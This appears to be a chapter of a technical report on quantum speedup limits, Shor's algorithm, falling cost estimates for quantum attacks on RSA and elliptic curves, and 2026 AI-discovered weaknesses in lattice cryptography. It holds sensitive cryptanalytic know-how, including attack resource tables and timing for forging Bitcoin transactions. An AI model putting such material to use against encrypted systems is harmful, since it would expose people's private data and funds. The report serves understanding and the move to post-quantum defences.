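In the four-bit example, the algorithm reads x₄ first. If x₄ is 0, the average of the remaining polynomial is 0.2, and if x₄ is 1, it is 0.7. The standard deviation is 0.1 in both cases, so one query gives a fair estimate.

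This process can't go on for long, because the influences of all the bits add up to at most 2T. Reading a bit reduces the expected total by exactly that bit's influence, and the theorem guarantees that each bit the computer reads has a reasonable amount. To predict the quantum algorithm's probability of "yes" to within an error a, on all but a fraction δ of inputs, Turturean shows that the classical computer needs at most

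(4T)⁸ / (a¹⁴ δ⁸)

queries. For fixed a and δ this grows as T⁸, so the quantum saving is only polynomial. The numbers are still enormous. For ten quantum queries, an error of 0.1 and a tenth of inputs excluded, the bound is about 7 × 10³⁴, so for inputs of any realistic size it is no better than reading everything.

### The proof through fractional certificates

PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of its run and later improved the result twice. Lean checked the final version. The best earlier results covered special cases. In August 2026, for example, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan covered quantum algorithms that make their queries in a fixed number of parallel rounds. After PSI shared its proof, the four wrote a simplified account of it.

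The central idea is a fractional certificate. An ordinary certificate for an input is a set of its bits that determines the answer. A fractional certificate gives every bit a weight. For any other input, the weights of the bits that differ must add up to at least the change in p. At the input 0000 in the example, a weight of 0.5 on x₄ and 0.1 on each of the other bits is enough. Flipping x₁ and x₂ together, for instance, raises p by 0.2, which equals the sum of their weights. The certificate's size is the sum of its weights, here 0.8.

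Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, lay out the argument roughly as follows.

1. A polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 has a fractional certificate of cost at most a constant times d² at every input, however many bits there are. Agarwal and Ben-David had already proved this, and it is the only step that uses the degree.
2. Choose a threshold t near the average of p and turn p into a yes-or-no function that asks whether p is above t. Dividing an input's old weights by the distance between p and t gives a certificate for the new function.
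3. A new inequality shows that if a yes-or-no function has cheap certificates for enough of its "yes" inputs and enough of its "no" inputs, some bit has a large influence. Inputs close to the threshold have very expensive certificates, but the inequality averages the reciprocals of the costs, so these inputs count for little.
4. Averaging over the choice of t turns the influential bit of the yes-or-no function into an influential bit of p.

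Most of the new mathematics is in the proof of the inequality. Each pair of a "yes" input and a "no" input forms opposite corners of a smaller cube. For each of these cubes, the proof uses a table of algebraic expressions with one row and one column for every "yes" input in the cube. The influences of the bits limit how large certain powers in the table's determinant can be, but the certificates force those powers to be large, so the influences can't all be tiny. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang proposed a plan based on certificates in 2023, but the inequality they hoped to prove turned out to be false. Turturean's inequality replaces it.

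Four days after the announcement, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) gave a proof only a few pages long in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had worked on this approach for four months with help from ChatGPT, and Turturean's inequality supplied the one missing ingredient. They start from a yes-or-no problem with a promise about its inputs and extend it to a function defined on every input, which may be wrong on a small share of the inputs the promise allows. A classical algorithm can compute this function by reading influential bits. If the promise holds for a fraction δ of all strings and a quantum algorithm needs Q queries, their classical algorithm uses about Q⁶/(εδ)² queries to be right on all but a fraction ε of the allowed inputs.

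This bound implies that an exponential saving on typical allowed inputs is possible only if the promise excludes all but an exponentially small share of strings, as Simon's does. But excluding that many strings is not enough to guarantee an exponential speedup. Among the 2ᴺ strings of N bits, only N + 1 have at most one 1, and Grover's quadratic speedup is still the best possible for deciding whether one of these strings contains a 1. The theorem narrows down where a superintelligence should look for exponential speedups, but it does not determine which of the remaining problems have them.

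### Few queries can still take a long time

*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) emphasizes that the theorem limits reads of the input, not total computing time. Before each query, the classical computer must find the input bit that most influences a polynomial describing the entire quantum algorithm, which could take exponential time. A quantum computer might therefore be exponentially faster on random inputs even though it saves few queries.

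Fortnow and Rogers asked in 1998 whether quantum computers can be shown to beat classical ones when both have a random oracle and running time also counts. The question is still open, and the theorem explains why it is hard. Blanc and colleagues note that proving such an advantage on more than a vanishing share of inputs would also prove that quantum computers outperform classical ones on some promise problem with no oracle. Conversely, an advantage without an oracle would still hold with a random one. So for yes-or-no problems, a random oracle creates hardly any quantum advantage that didn't already exist without it.

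### Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem

The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions. Yamakawa and Zhandry's counterexample for search uses an error-correcting code. The code is a fixed, public set of n-symbol strings chosen so that any two differ in many places. A random oracle marks each possible symbol at each position as good or bad, and the task is to find a string in the code whose symbols are all good.

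Either requirement is easy to meet by itself. A classical computer can find a good symbol for each position separately, but the resulting string will almost certainly not be in the code. It can also pick a string from the code, but if half the possible symbols at each position are good, a string of length 100 will have all good symbols only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The code is still large enough to contain many solutions, and checking a proposed one takes only n queries.

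The quantum algorithm prepares one superposition of all strings with good symbols, which is easy because the positions are independent, and another of all strings in the code. It then needs to multiply their amplitudes so that only strings in both remain. Quantum gates cannot multiply amplitudes directly, but after a Fourier transform, the multiplication becomes adding random errors to strings from a related code and then removing them. For a suitable code, an efficient decoder can remove nearly all of these errors. Transforming back gives a superposition mostly of solutions. The algorithm makes polynomially many queries, while any classical algorithm needs exponentially many.

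The oracle here is completely random, so all the structure is in the code, which both kinds of computer can inspect. The result doesn't conflict with the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, because the quantum algorithm can return a different solution on every run. Each bit of the output is a yes-or-no answer, so a classical computer could estimate the probability that it is 1. But these estimates don't show which bits occur together in a single solution. Estimating the probability of a whole solution doesn't help either, because that probability is far smaller than the error the theorem allows.

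### The claim that quantum supremacy is dead

When PSI announced its proof, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Quantum supremacy means using a quantum computer to do a task that no classical computer could complete in a reasonable time.

Aaronson called the post intellectually dishonest and replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of supremacy, for yes-or-no problems on random oracles. He said that he and Ambainis had conjectured all along that this kind did not exist.

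Aaronson is right about the scope of the theorem. Even the experiments that made the term "quantum supremacy" famous fall outside it, because their task is to draw random samples from the output of a known circuit, which involves neither a yes-or-no question nor a black box.

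## Factoring, discrete logarithms and the cryptography in use today

Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a secret key, or check a signature, over an open network. The older public-key systems, which still protect much of the internet, rely on the difficulty of either factoring or the discrete logarithm. Both problems contain a hidden period, which Shor's algorithm finds much as Simon's algorithm finds a hidden pattern, but with a Fourier transform in place of the last round of Hadamard gates.

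RSA's security relies on the difficulty of factoring. The owner of an RSA key multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product, N. Anyone who can factor N can calculate the private key. In the common version, RSA-2048, N has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits.

### Turning factoring into period finding

Pick a number a that shares no factor with N, and take the remainders of its powers after division by N. For N = 15 and a = 7 they are

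1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, …

The remainders always return to 1 and then repeat. The length of one cycle is the period, r, which is 4 here. Because aʳ leaves a remainder of 1, N divides aʳ − 1, and if r is even this number splits into two parts:

aʳ − 1 = (a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1)

N divides the product. If it divides neither part alone, each part shares a factor with N, and Euclid's method for computing common divisors finds it quickly. In the example, 7² is 49, so the parts are 48 and 50. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5.

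Some bases fail, such as a = 14, which has period 2 and gives the parts 13 and 15. The first shares no factor with 15 and the second is 15 itself, so neither reveals the factors 3 and 5. But when N is the product of two different odd primes, a random base works at least half the time.

Every step except finding the period r is easy on an ordinary computer. For RSA-2048, r can be hundreds of digits long, so listing the powers until they repeat would take far too long.

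### How a quantum computer finds the period

For N = 15 and a = 7, the quantum part goes as follows.

1. Put eight qubits into an equal superposition of every x from 0 to 255. The number of values, Q, is a power of two and at least N², which is 225 here.
2. Compute the remainder of 7ˣ in a second set of qubits. The programmer calculates 7, 7², 7⁴, 7⁸ and so on in advance, and the circuit multiplies together the ones that match the 1s in the binary form of x. This takes at most eight multiplications here and about 4,096 for RSA-2048.
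3. Measure the second set. Suppose the result is 4. The first set then holds only 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 254, which is 64 values with amplitude 1/8 each. They are one period apart, but as in Simon's problem, measuring now would not reveal the spacing.
4. Apply the quantum Fourier transform, which changes each |x⟩ into

   (1/√Q) Σ e^(2πixy/Q) |y⟩, summed over all y from 0 to Q − 1

5. Measure y.

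After the transform, the amplitude of each y is a sum of 64 contributions. We can picture them as arrows of equal length, each turned by y/64 of a full circle from the one before. If y is a multiple of 64, every arrow points the same way. For any other y, the arrows spread evenly around the circle and cancel. A measurement therefore gives 0, 64, 128 or 192, each with probability 1/4. A different remainder in step 3 would rotate all the arrows together and leave these probabilities unchanged.

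Dividing the outcome by 256 gives a fraction whose denominator suggests the period. The outcomes 64 and 192 give 1/4 and 3/4, so r = 4. The outcome 128 gives 1/2, which suggests a period of 2, but 7² leaves a remainder of 4 instead of 1, so the guess fails. An outcome of 0 gives no information about the period. The computer repeats any run that fails.

The fractions are rarely this neat, because most periods don't divide Q exactly. To factor 21 with base 2, the computer uses Q = 512, and 85 is a likely outcome. An ordinary computer then writes 85/512 as a continued fraction:

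1/(6 + 1/(42 + 1/2))

Cutting the continued fraction off early gives 1/6 and then 42/253, which are unusually good approximations for the size of their denominators. The period must be less than 21, so it is 6, the only denominator small enough. Half the period is 3, and 2³ is 8. The numbers on either side of 8, 7 and 9, share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. Q has to be at least N² so that only one fraction with a small enough denominator lies close enough to the measured value.

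The quantum Fourier transform takes only about n²/2 gates for n qubits. The multiplications take most of the gates, roughly n³ for an n-bit number if the circuit uses schoolbook multiplication. The running time of the best published classical method, the number field sieve, grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

### Discrete logarithms and elliptic curves

The seventh power of 2 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 after division by 23. Calculating such a remainder is easy even when the numbers are huge. Recovering the exponent 7 from 2, 13 and 23 is a discrete logarithm problem. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two people each choose a secret exponent and send each other the resulting remainder. Each then raises the number they received to their own exponent and takes the remainder again, which gives them both the same key. An eavesdropper who could calculate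 discrete logarithms could find the key too.

Shor's algorithm for this problem takes two inputs, x and y, and computes the remainder of 2ˣ × 13ʸ. Since 13 is the remainder of 2⁷, this equals the remainder of 2^(x + 7y), which stays the same when x goes up by 7 and y goes down by 1. The secret is therefore part of a two-dimensional period. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, and in an idealized version of the algorithm, Fourier transforms of that length leave only the outcomes (c, d) for which d and 7c differ by a multiple of 11. If the measurement gives c = 3 and d = 10, the secret must be 7, because that is the only number below 11 that leaves a remainder of 10 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 11.

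Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces the remainders with points on a curve. Bitcoin's curve has the equation y² = x³ + 7, where the two sides need only leave the same remainder when divided by a 256-bit prime. A geometric rule adds any two points to give a third. The owner of a key chooses a secret number k, adds together k copies of a fixed point G, and publishes the result. Because this addition also commutes, and repeatedly adding G eventually cycles through the same points, the same quantum method recovers k.

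The best published classical attacks on a well-chosen 256-bit elliptic curve take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Faster classical attacks exist for RSA, so RSA needs much longer keys for similar security. Engineers often prefer elliptic curves because their keys are short. But longer keys take a larger quantum computer to break, so breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would probably take a smaller machine than breaking RSA.

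A large enough quantum computer would break RSA, Diffie–Hellman in both its original and elliptic-curve forms, and elliptic-curve signatures. Elliptic curves alone help to protect web traffic, private messages, software updates, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). Shor's algorithm doesn't break ciphers such as AES, or the hash functions used in Bitcoin mining, where Grover's quadratic speedup is far too small to matter. But an attacker who can break the exchange that delivered a cipher's key can use that key to decrypt the messages.

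### Falling estimates of the cost

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring an RSA-2048 number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week, using essentially the same assumptions about hardware. The reduction in qubits came from better arithmetic and more compact error correction.

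Several groups published lower figures in 2026. Google's team (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues) estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take fewer than 500,000 qubits. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, designed machines that hold neutral atoms in beams of light and move them during the calculation. Webster and colleagues proposed Pinnacle, a superconducting design for breaking RSA-2048. In the table, an error rate of 0.1 percent means about one physical operation in a thousand goes wrong, and a cycle is one round of checking for errors.

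| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Runtime | Error rate | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 98,000 | About a month | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | About 0.1% | 1 millisecond |
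| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days | 0.07% | 1 millisecond |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days | About 0.1% | 1 millisecond |

Other designs use trapped ions or "cat" qubits. A cat qubit stores information in a microwave resonator in a way that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error, so the machine needs fewer qubits to correct the other.

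Much of the variation comes from error correction. Google's design uses the surface code, in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours on a flat grid, and needs about 400 physical qubits for every logical one. Movable atoms can interact over long distances, which allows much denser codes. One of the codes in the atomic design stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 physical ones, although the machine needs more atoms for processing. Pinnacle also relies on long-range connections, but between superconducting circuits that engineers cannot easily move. Babbush and colleagues caution that Pinnacle needs ten connections per qubit, and that nobody has simulated its codes extensively or found an efficient way to decode them.

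Speed accounts for much of the rest. One of Google's circuits needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The team allows about 15 microseconds per gate, mostly for the control electronics to react to measurements, so the circuits take the 18 to 23 minutes shown in the table. The atomic machine with 11,961 qubits runs the 90-million-gate circuit one gate at a time, at about a quarter of a second per gate. The larger atomic machines save time by running many gates at once, but Cain and colleagues describe the qubit counts for these machines as preliminary.

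The design with the fewest qubits is not the fastest. The most compact atomic design uses 9,739 qubits, but at its time per gate, breaking a single elliptic-curve key would take about two and a half years. Breaking RSA-2048 would take decades on an atomic machine of roughly that size. The one-millisecond cycle is also an assumption, and a recent experiment on a smaller system needed several milliseconds.

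A fast quantum computer could threaten payments as people make them. Half of the elliptic-curve calculation depends only on public constants, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing someone's public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so the attacker would sometimes have time to forge a competing one. A slow machine could attack only keys that stay visible for longer. In some other cryptocurrency systems, one quantum calculation on the fixed public settings would also yield a secret that attackers could then reuse on ordinary computers.

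Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits because they thought publishing them had become too dangerous. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the secret information behind it. A program tested the secret circuit for adding points on the curve, the part of the attack that takes the most computation, on 9,000 random inputs. The proof shows that a circuit of the stated size passed this test.

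Although someone would still have to build the machine, a superintelligence could probably further reduce the number of qubits and the runtime required, since most of the reduction so far came from better ideas rather than better qubits. Cain and colleagues think denser codes might halve the number of qubits in their smallest machines, but they expect larger reductions to require more compact algorithms and more accurate hardware. They see more room to shorten the runtime, which they think better methods alone could cut by a factor of ten or more.

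### Recording traffic to decrypt later

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and wait for a machine that can break it. The recording includes the public messages from the key exchange, which are all that Shor's algorithm needs. If someone sends a medical file in 2027 that must stay private for 20 years, the old systems protect it only if nobody builds a suitable machine before 2047. Upgrading later does not protect traffic that an attacker has already copied. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

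Signatures are less exposed to this. Forging an old signature is of little use once everyone has stopped trusting the key, so organizations have usually replaced key exchange first. But keys that people cannot replace remain at risk. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins secured by an early type of script that displays the public key, and many of these probably belong to owners who have lost access.

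The speed of the first machines would determine how much recorded traffic an attacker could read. Older web connections often relied on one long-lasting RSA key, so a single factorization could open years of recordings. Newer connections create fresh keys for each session, so the attacker has to break each session separately. A machine that takes ten days per key could open about 36 sessions a year, while one that takes 18 minutes could open 80 a day.

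Companies and governments have begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it already protects about 70 percent of the country's internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

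### The weaknesses that AI companies found

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA still urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The next day Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but he did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

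Anthropic and OpenAI gave more information in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so fixing software would not remove them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. They are unrelated to the research on lattice cryptography Anthropic had published a few days earlier. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

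The companies did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or say how much computation an attack would take. They also did not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and Whitehouse declined to answer that question. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) notes that AI, not quantum computers, discovered the flaws, but this leaves open what kind of machine could exploit them.

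In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda argues that the attack is probably classical, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a large advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies did not mention one. He also infers that the attack weakens 256-bit elliptic curves, because the NSA told organizations to look for those curves in their systems but accepted larger curves and RSA as temporary substitutes.

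His first inference is the stronger one. The agencies described the discoveries as a threat alongside quantum computing, which fits a classical attack but doesn't prove one. The list of algorithms is weaker evidence, because the NSA had not approved 256-bit curves for classified systems even before the discoveries. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't call any of the listed algorithms broken. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves could be at risk. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) treats such remarks as hints that may or may not rest on non-public information.

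### Breaking codes without a quantum computer

People trust systems built on factoring and discrete logarithms because decades of attacks have failed, not because anyone has proved them secure. The December findings show that AI can succeed where those attempts failed. If the attacks it found are classical, AI has weakened some of today's cryptography before anyone has built a quantum computer able to run Shor's algorithm on it. A superintelligence might go further, and might not need a quantum computer to read much of the encrypted traffic that attackers are now storing.

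But a weakness may not lead to a practical attack. Suppose a new classical method reduced the work of breaking a 256-bit curve from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰. Cryptographers would consider this a major break, yet a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years. If the attack took 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need about two weeks. The agencies' wording is compatible with both an attack that is possible but very expensive and one that is still out of reach.

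In the first case, a quantum computer would still give a superintelligence a large advantage, because Shor's algorithm breaks these systems in polynomial time. Users could counter many partial classical attacks with longer keys, but these would be a poor defence against a quantum computer, since doubling a key's length multiplies the number of gates Shor's algorithm needs by only about eight.

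## Whether lattice and hash-based cryptography resists quantum attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both rely on lattice problems. The third, SLH-DSA, produces signatures using only a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that looks random. Shor's algorithm breaks none of them, but nobody has proved that they resist every quantum attack. ML-KEM matters most for now because most web servers and browsers already support it, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

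### Linear equations with errors

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on a version of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that are slightly wrong. Ngo, in *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli*, gives a small example in which all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11:

5s₁ + 2s₂ = 5
s₁ − 3s₂ = 4
4s₁ + 7s₂ = 7

Solving these equations with school algebra gives s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3. Suppose the owner of the secret adds small errors of 1, 0 and −1 to the right-hand sides and publishes 6, 4 and 6 instead. Solving the first two equations as if they were exact now gives 8 and 5, far from the secret. The usual method multiplies equations by numbers and adds them together, so it also multiplies and adds the errors. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors soon become large enough to hide the secret.

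An attacker could still try all 121 possible pairs in this example. Five of them fit the three equations to within 1, so a real system publishes enough equations to leave only one good fit. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns and takes remainders after division by 3,329.

LWE is also a problem about lattices. Each choice of s₁ and s₂ gives three exact left-hand sides, and these triples, with any multiples of 11 added to their entries, form a regular grid in three dimensions. The published triple (6, 4, 6) is close to (5, 4, 7), the grid point given by the secret. Finding a nearby grid point is easy in three dimensions, but the running time of the best general methods, called sieves, grows exponentially with the dimension d. *Beyond LWE* gives these times as roughly 2^(0.292d) on a classical computer and 2^(0.257d) on a quantum computer with a large quantum memory. At d = 400,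 the quantum computer is about 16,000 times faster, whereas a quadratic speedup would make it more than 10¹⁷ times faster.

Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005 and gave a strong reason to trust it. He proved that an efficient method for solving random LWE problems would give an efficient quantum method for finding fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. Factoring has no comparable theorem. But the lattice problems in Regev's proof ask only for approximate answers and are probably not NP-complete, so they probably fall between "easy" and "NP-complete", where Shor thought new quantum speedups were most likely.

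### The symmetry in the standards

A plain LWE key with 512 unknowns and 512 equations needs a table of 262,144 coefficients. ML-KEM needs far fewer because it reuses them. With blocks of size four instead of its actual 256, each block of the table would look like this:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −d | −c | −b |
| b | a | −d | −c |
| c | b | a | −d |
| d | c | b | a |

Each column of a block is the previous one shifted down a place, with the bottom number moved to the top and its sign flipped, so four numbers determine all sixteen entries of a 4-by-4 block. The pattern comes from multiplication in a number system called a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, whose degree is the block size n. ML-KEM arranges the blocks in a k-by-k grid, where k is the rank. The smallest version has rank 2, so its four blocks need only 4 × 256 = 1,024 coefficients. The resulting lattice is a module lattice,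 and the problem is Module-LWE, or Ring-LWE if there is a single block.

The saving gives the lattice a symmetry that an attacker might exploit. Shifting a lattice point's coordinates down within every block, with the same sign flip, always gives another lattice point.

Quantum algorithms from 2014 to 2017 exploited this kind of structure in lattices of rank 1. The simplest of these lattices consists of all multiples of one element of the ring. A quantum algorithm related to Shor's finds an element that generates the lattice, and a classical method then looks for a shorter one. Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski extended the approach to all rank-1 lattices of this family, but the vector it finds can be about e^√n times as long as the shortest nonzero vector. Attacking Ring-LWE requires a vector at most a fixed power of n times as long as the shortest, so the standards were not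 in danger.

### From lattices to the dihedral group

Regev had found another possible line of attack in 2002, through the dihedral hidden subgroup problem. He started with a lattice in which one vector, s, is much shorter than the others. In outline, a quantum computer prepares a superposition of lattice points in two copies, labelled 0 and 1. It divides space into boxes slightly larger than s and measures which box the state is in. Usually one point from each copy survives, and the two differ by s:

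(|0, x⟩ + |1, x + s⟩)/√2

A query in the dihedral problem produces the same kind of state, with s as the hidden reflection. Sometimes the wall of a box separates the two points, and only one survives. The surviving point carries no information about s, and the computer can't detect when this happens.

Kuperberg's algorithm solves the dihedral problem in about 2^√(log N) steps, but for a lattice of dimension 500, Regev's method produces an N with about a million binary digits. Kuperberg's algorithm would then take around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants, which is much slower than sieving. It also combines a huge number of states, so even rare bad states would spoil the result.

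A polynomial-time dihedral algorithm that needed only polynomially many states would break lattice cryptography. In August 2026, Daniel Simon, whose hidden-pattern algorithm had inspired Shor's, claimed to have found one, but his argument failed. He has not withdrawn the claim, though *Beyond LWE* finds that his October reply to critics doesn't repair the argument.

*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors (LWE) when the errors are small enough. Chen withdrew the claim eight days later, after Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick each found the same mistake in the algorithm's ninth step.

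### Too few quantum states to attack LWE

Researchers have made more progress when the secret is a list of n numbers and the modulus q (the divisor used to take remainders) has only small prime factors. After a Fourier transform, each state becomes a single qubit labeled with a known list of n numbers. If every number in the label is a multiple of q/2, the qubit reveals whether a certain sum of the secret's entries is odd or even. The algorithm therefore works toward such labels by making their numbers more divisible.

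If q is a power of two, this is fairly simple. Among any n + 1 labels, some subset adds up to a list of even numbers. A suitable measurement merges the qubits in that subset into one, whose label is the sum of their labels with some signs flipped. Flipping signs doesn't change whether a number is even, so the new label is always divisible by 2. Repeating the process makes labels divisible by 4, then 8, and so on.

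Each round merges up to n + 1 qubits into one. With n = 500 unknowns and q = 2¹², eleven rounds could use about 5 × 10²⁹ states. In general, the number of states is about n^(log q), which is quasi-polynomial if q is a fixed power of n. Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this type for powers of two in *A Quasi-polynomial Time Algorithm for the Extrapolated Dihedral Coset Problem*. For other primes, merging leaves unwanted nonlinear terms in the qubit's phase. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* shows how to cancel them one degree at a time. ChatGPT found that paper's main algorithm in July 2026 in a conversation with Aparna Gupte. Boucher, Fouque and Shen (2026) independently found another method for powers of a single prime, described in *Cyclotomic Cosets*.

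None of this breaks LWE. The known ways of turning LWE equations into such quantum states produce only polynomially many clean ones, but these algorithms need quasi-polynomially many. An algorithm that needed fewer states might remove the obstacle, as might a cleaner way to prepare them.

### Anthropic's algorithm for module lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. Unreleased Claude models produced the research. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. Some of the cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists from universities and industry.

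CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, apart from polynomial factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n is the ring's degree, k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. The best practical attacks ignore the algebraic structure. To a sieve, a module lattice is an ordinary lattice of dimension about nk, and the cost is exponential in that product. Anthropic's algorithm exploits the ring, which makes the degree and the rank matter in different ways. For a fixed rank, the cost grows only quasi-polynomially with the degree, but it still grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank.

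This also helps explain why the algorithm doesn't threaten unstructured lattices. An unstructured lattice is the extreme case in which every block has size 1 and the rank equals the whole dimension, so there is no ring to exploit. If someone removed the exponential dependence on rank, unstructured lattices might be vulnerable too.

CIRG used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate how many operations it would need. Even at the smallest standard sizes, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. With n = 256, n^(log n) is only 2⁶⁴, but the rank and the hidden constants multiply the exponent, and a factor of 16 is enough to turn 2⁶⁴ into 2¹⁰²⁴. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and they are already far out of reach.

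The result matters more for how security grows with the ring's degree, n. If n rose from 256 to 65,536, the exponent of an exponential-time attack would become 256 times as large, but (log n)² would become only four times as large. Larger rings therefore add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. But the standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing the rank, and a higher rank makes Anthropic's attack harder.

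Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He had asked in 2022 why standards bodies didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and felt that events had proved him right. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson says the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank. His first statement is too strong for the standards as people use them, but he was right to worry about structure.

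Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. Three companion papers strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG calls this meaningful evidence for their security. It is stronger evidence than most failed searches provide, because Anthropic's models had just succeeded on a related problem. But its strength depends on how much effort went into the search, and CIRG has asked AI companies to report which attacks they tried and how hard they tried them.

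CIRG expects improvements to the algorithm soon but still recommends moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support. It also encourages hybrid systems, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break more than one. NIST has chosen HQC, whose security depends on how hard it is to correct errors in a code, as a backup for ML-KEM.

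### Classical attacks found in 2026

A superintelligence might not need a quantum computer to exploit the structure of a lattice. In July, Anthropic published a classical attack that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. The attack targets HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognizing that two lattices are the same apart from a rotation. Earlier work had shown that an unexpected symmetry of the lattice would allow a faster attack. It had not shown whether an attacker could find such a symmetry, but Claude found one.

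Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. The attack would recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, in an estimated 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴. At a billion steps per second, that is under five minutes instead of almost 600 years. The attack still takes exponential time, so larger keys remain out of reach, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to provide its intended security. Its designers have since withdrawn the scheme. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the researcher who supervised the work was not a specialist in lattices.

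Other classical attacks have so far had only theoretical importance. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under the cryptographer Nigel Smart's direction, turns the equations of structured LWE into the kind of network that the new 3-SAT algorithms can evaluate. The attack takes slightly less than exponential time when the secrets are made of 0s and 1s and the errors are sufficiently small, but it would beat older methods only on astronomically large problems.

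There has also been some progress against unstructured LWE. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a classical algorithm that takes about 2^(cn/log log n) steps, where c is a constant, for certain combinations of modulus and error size. log log n grows so slowly that it is still below 3 for a million unknowns. Hu's analysis doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM.

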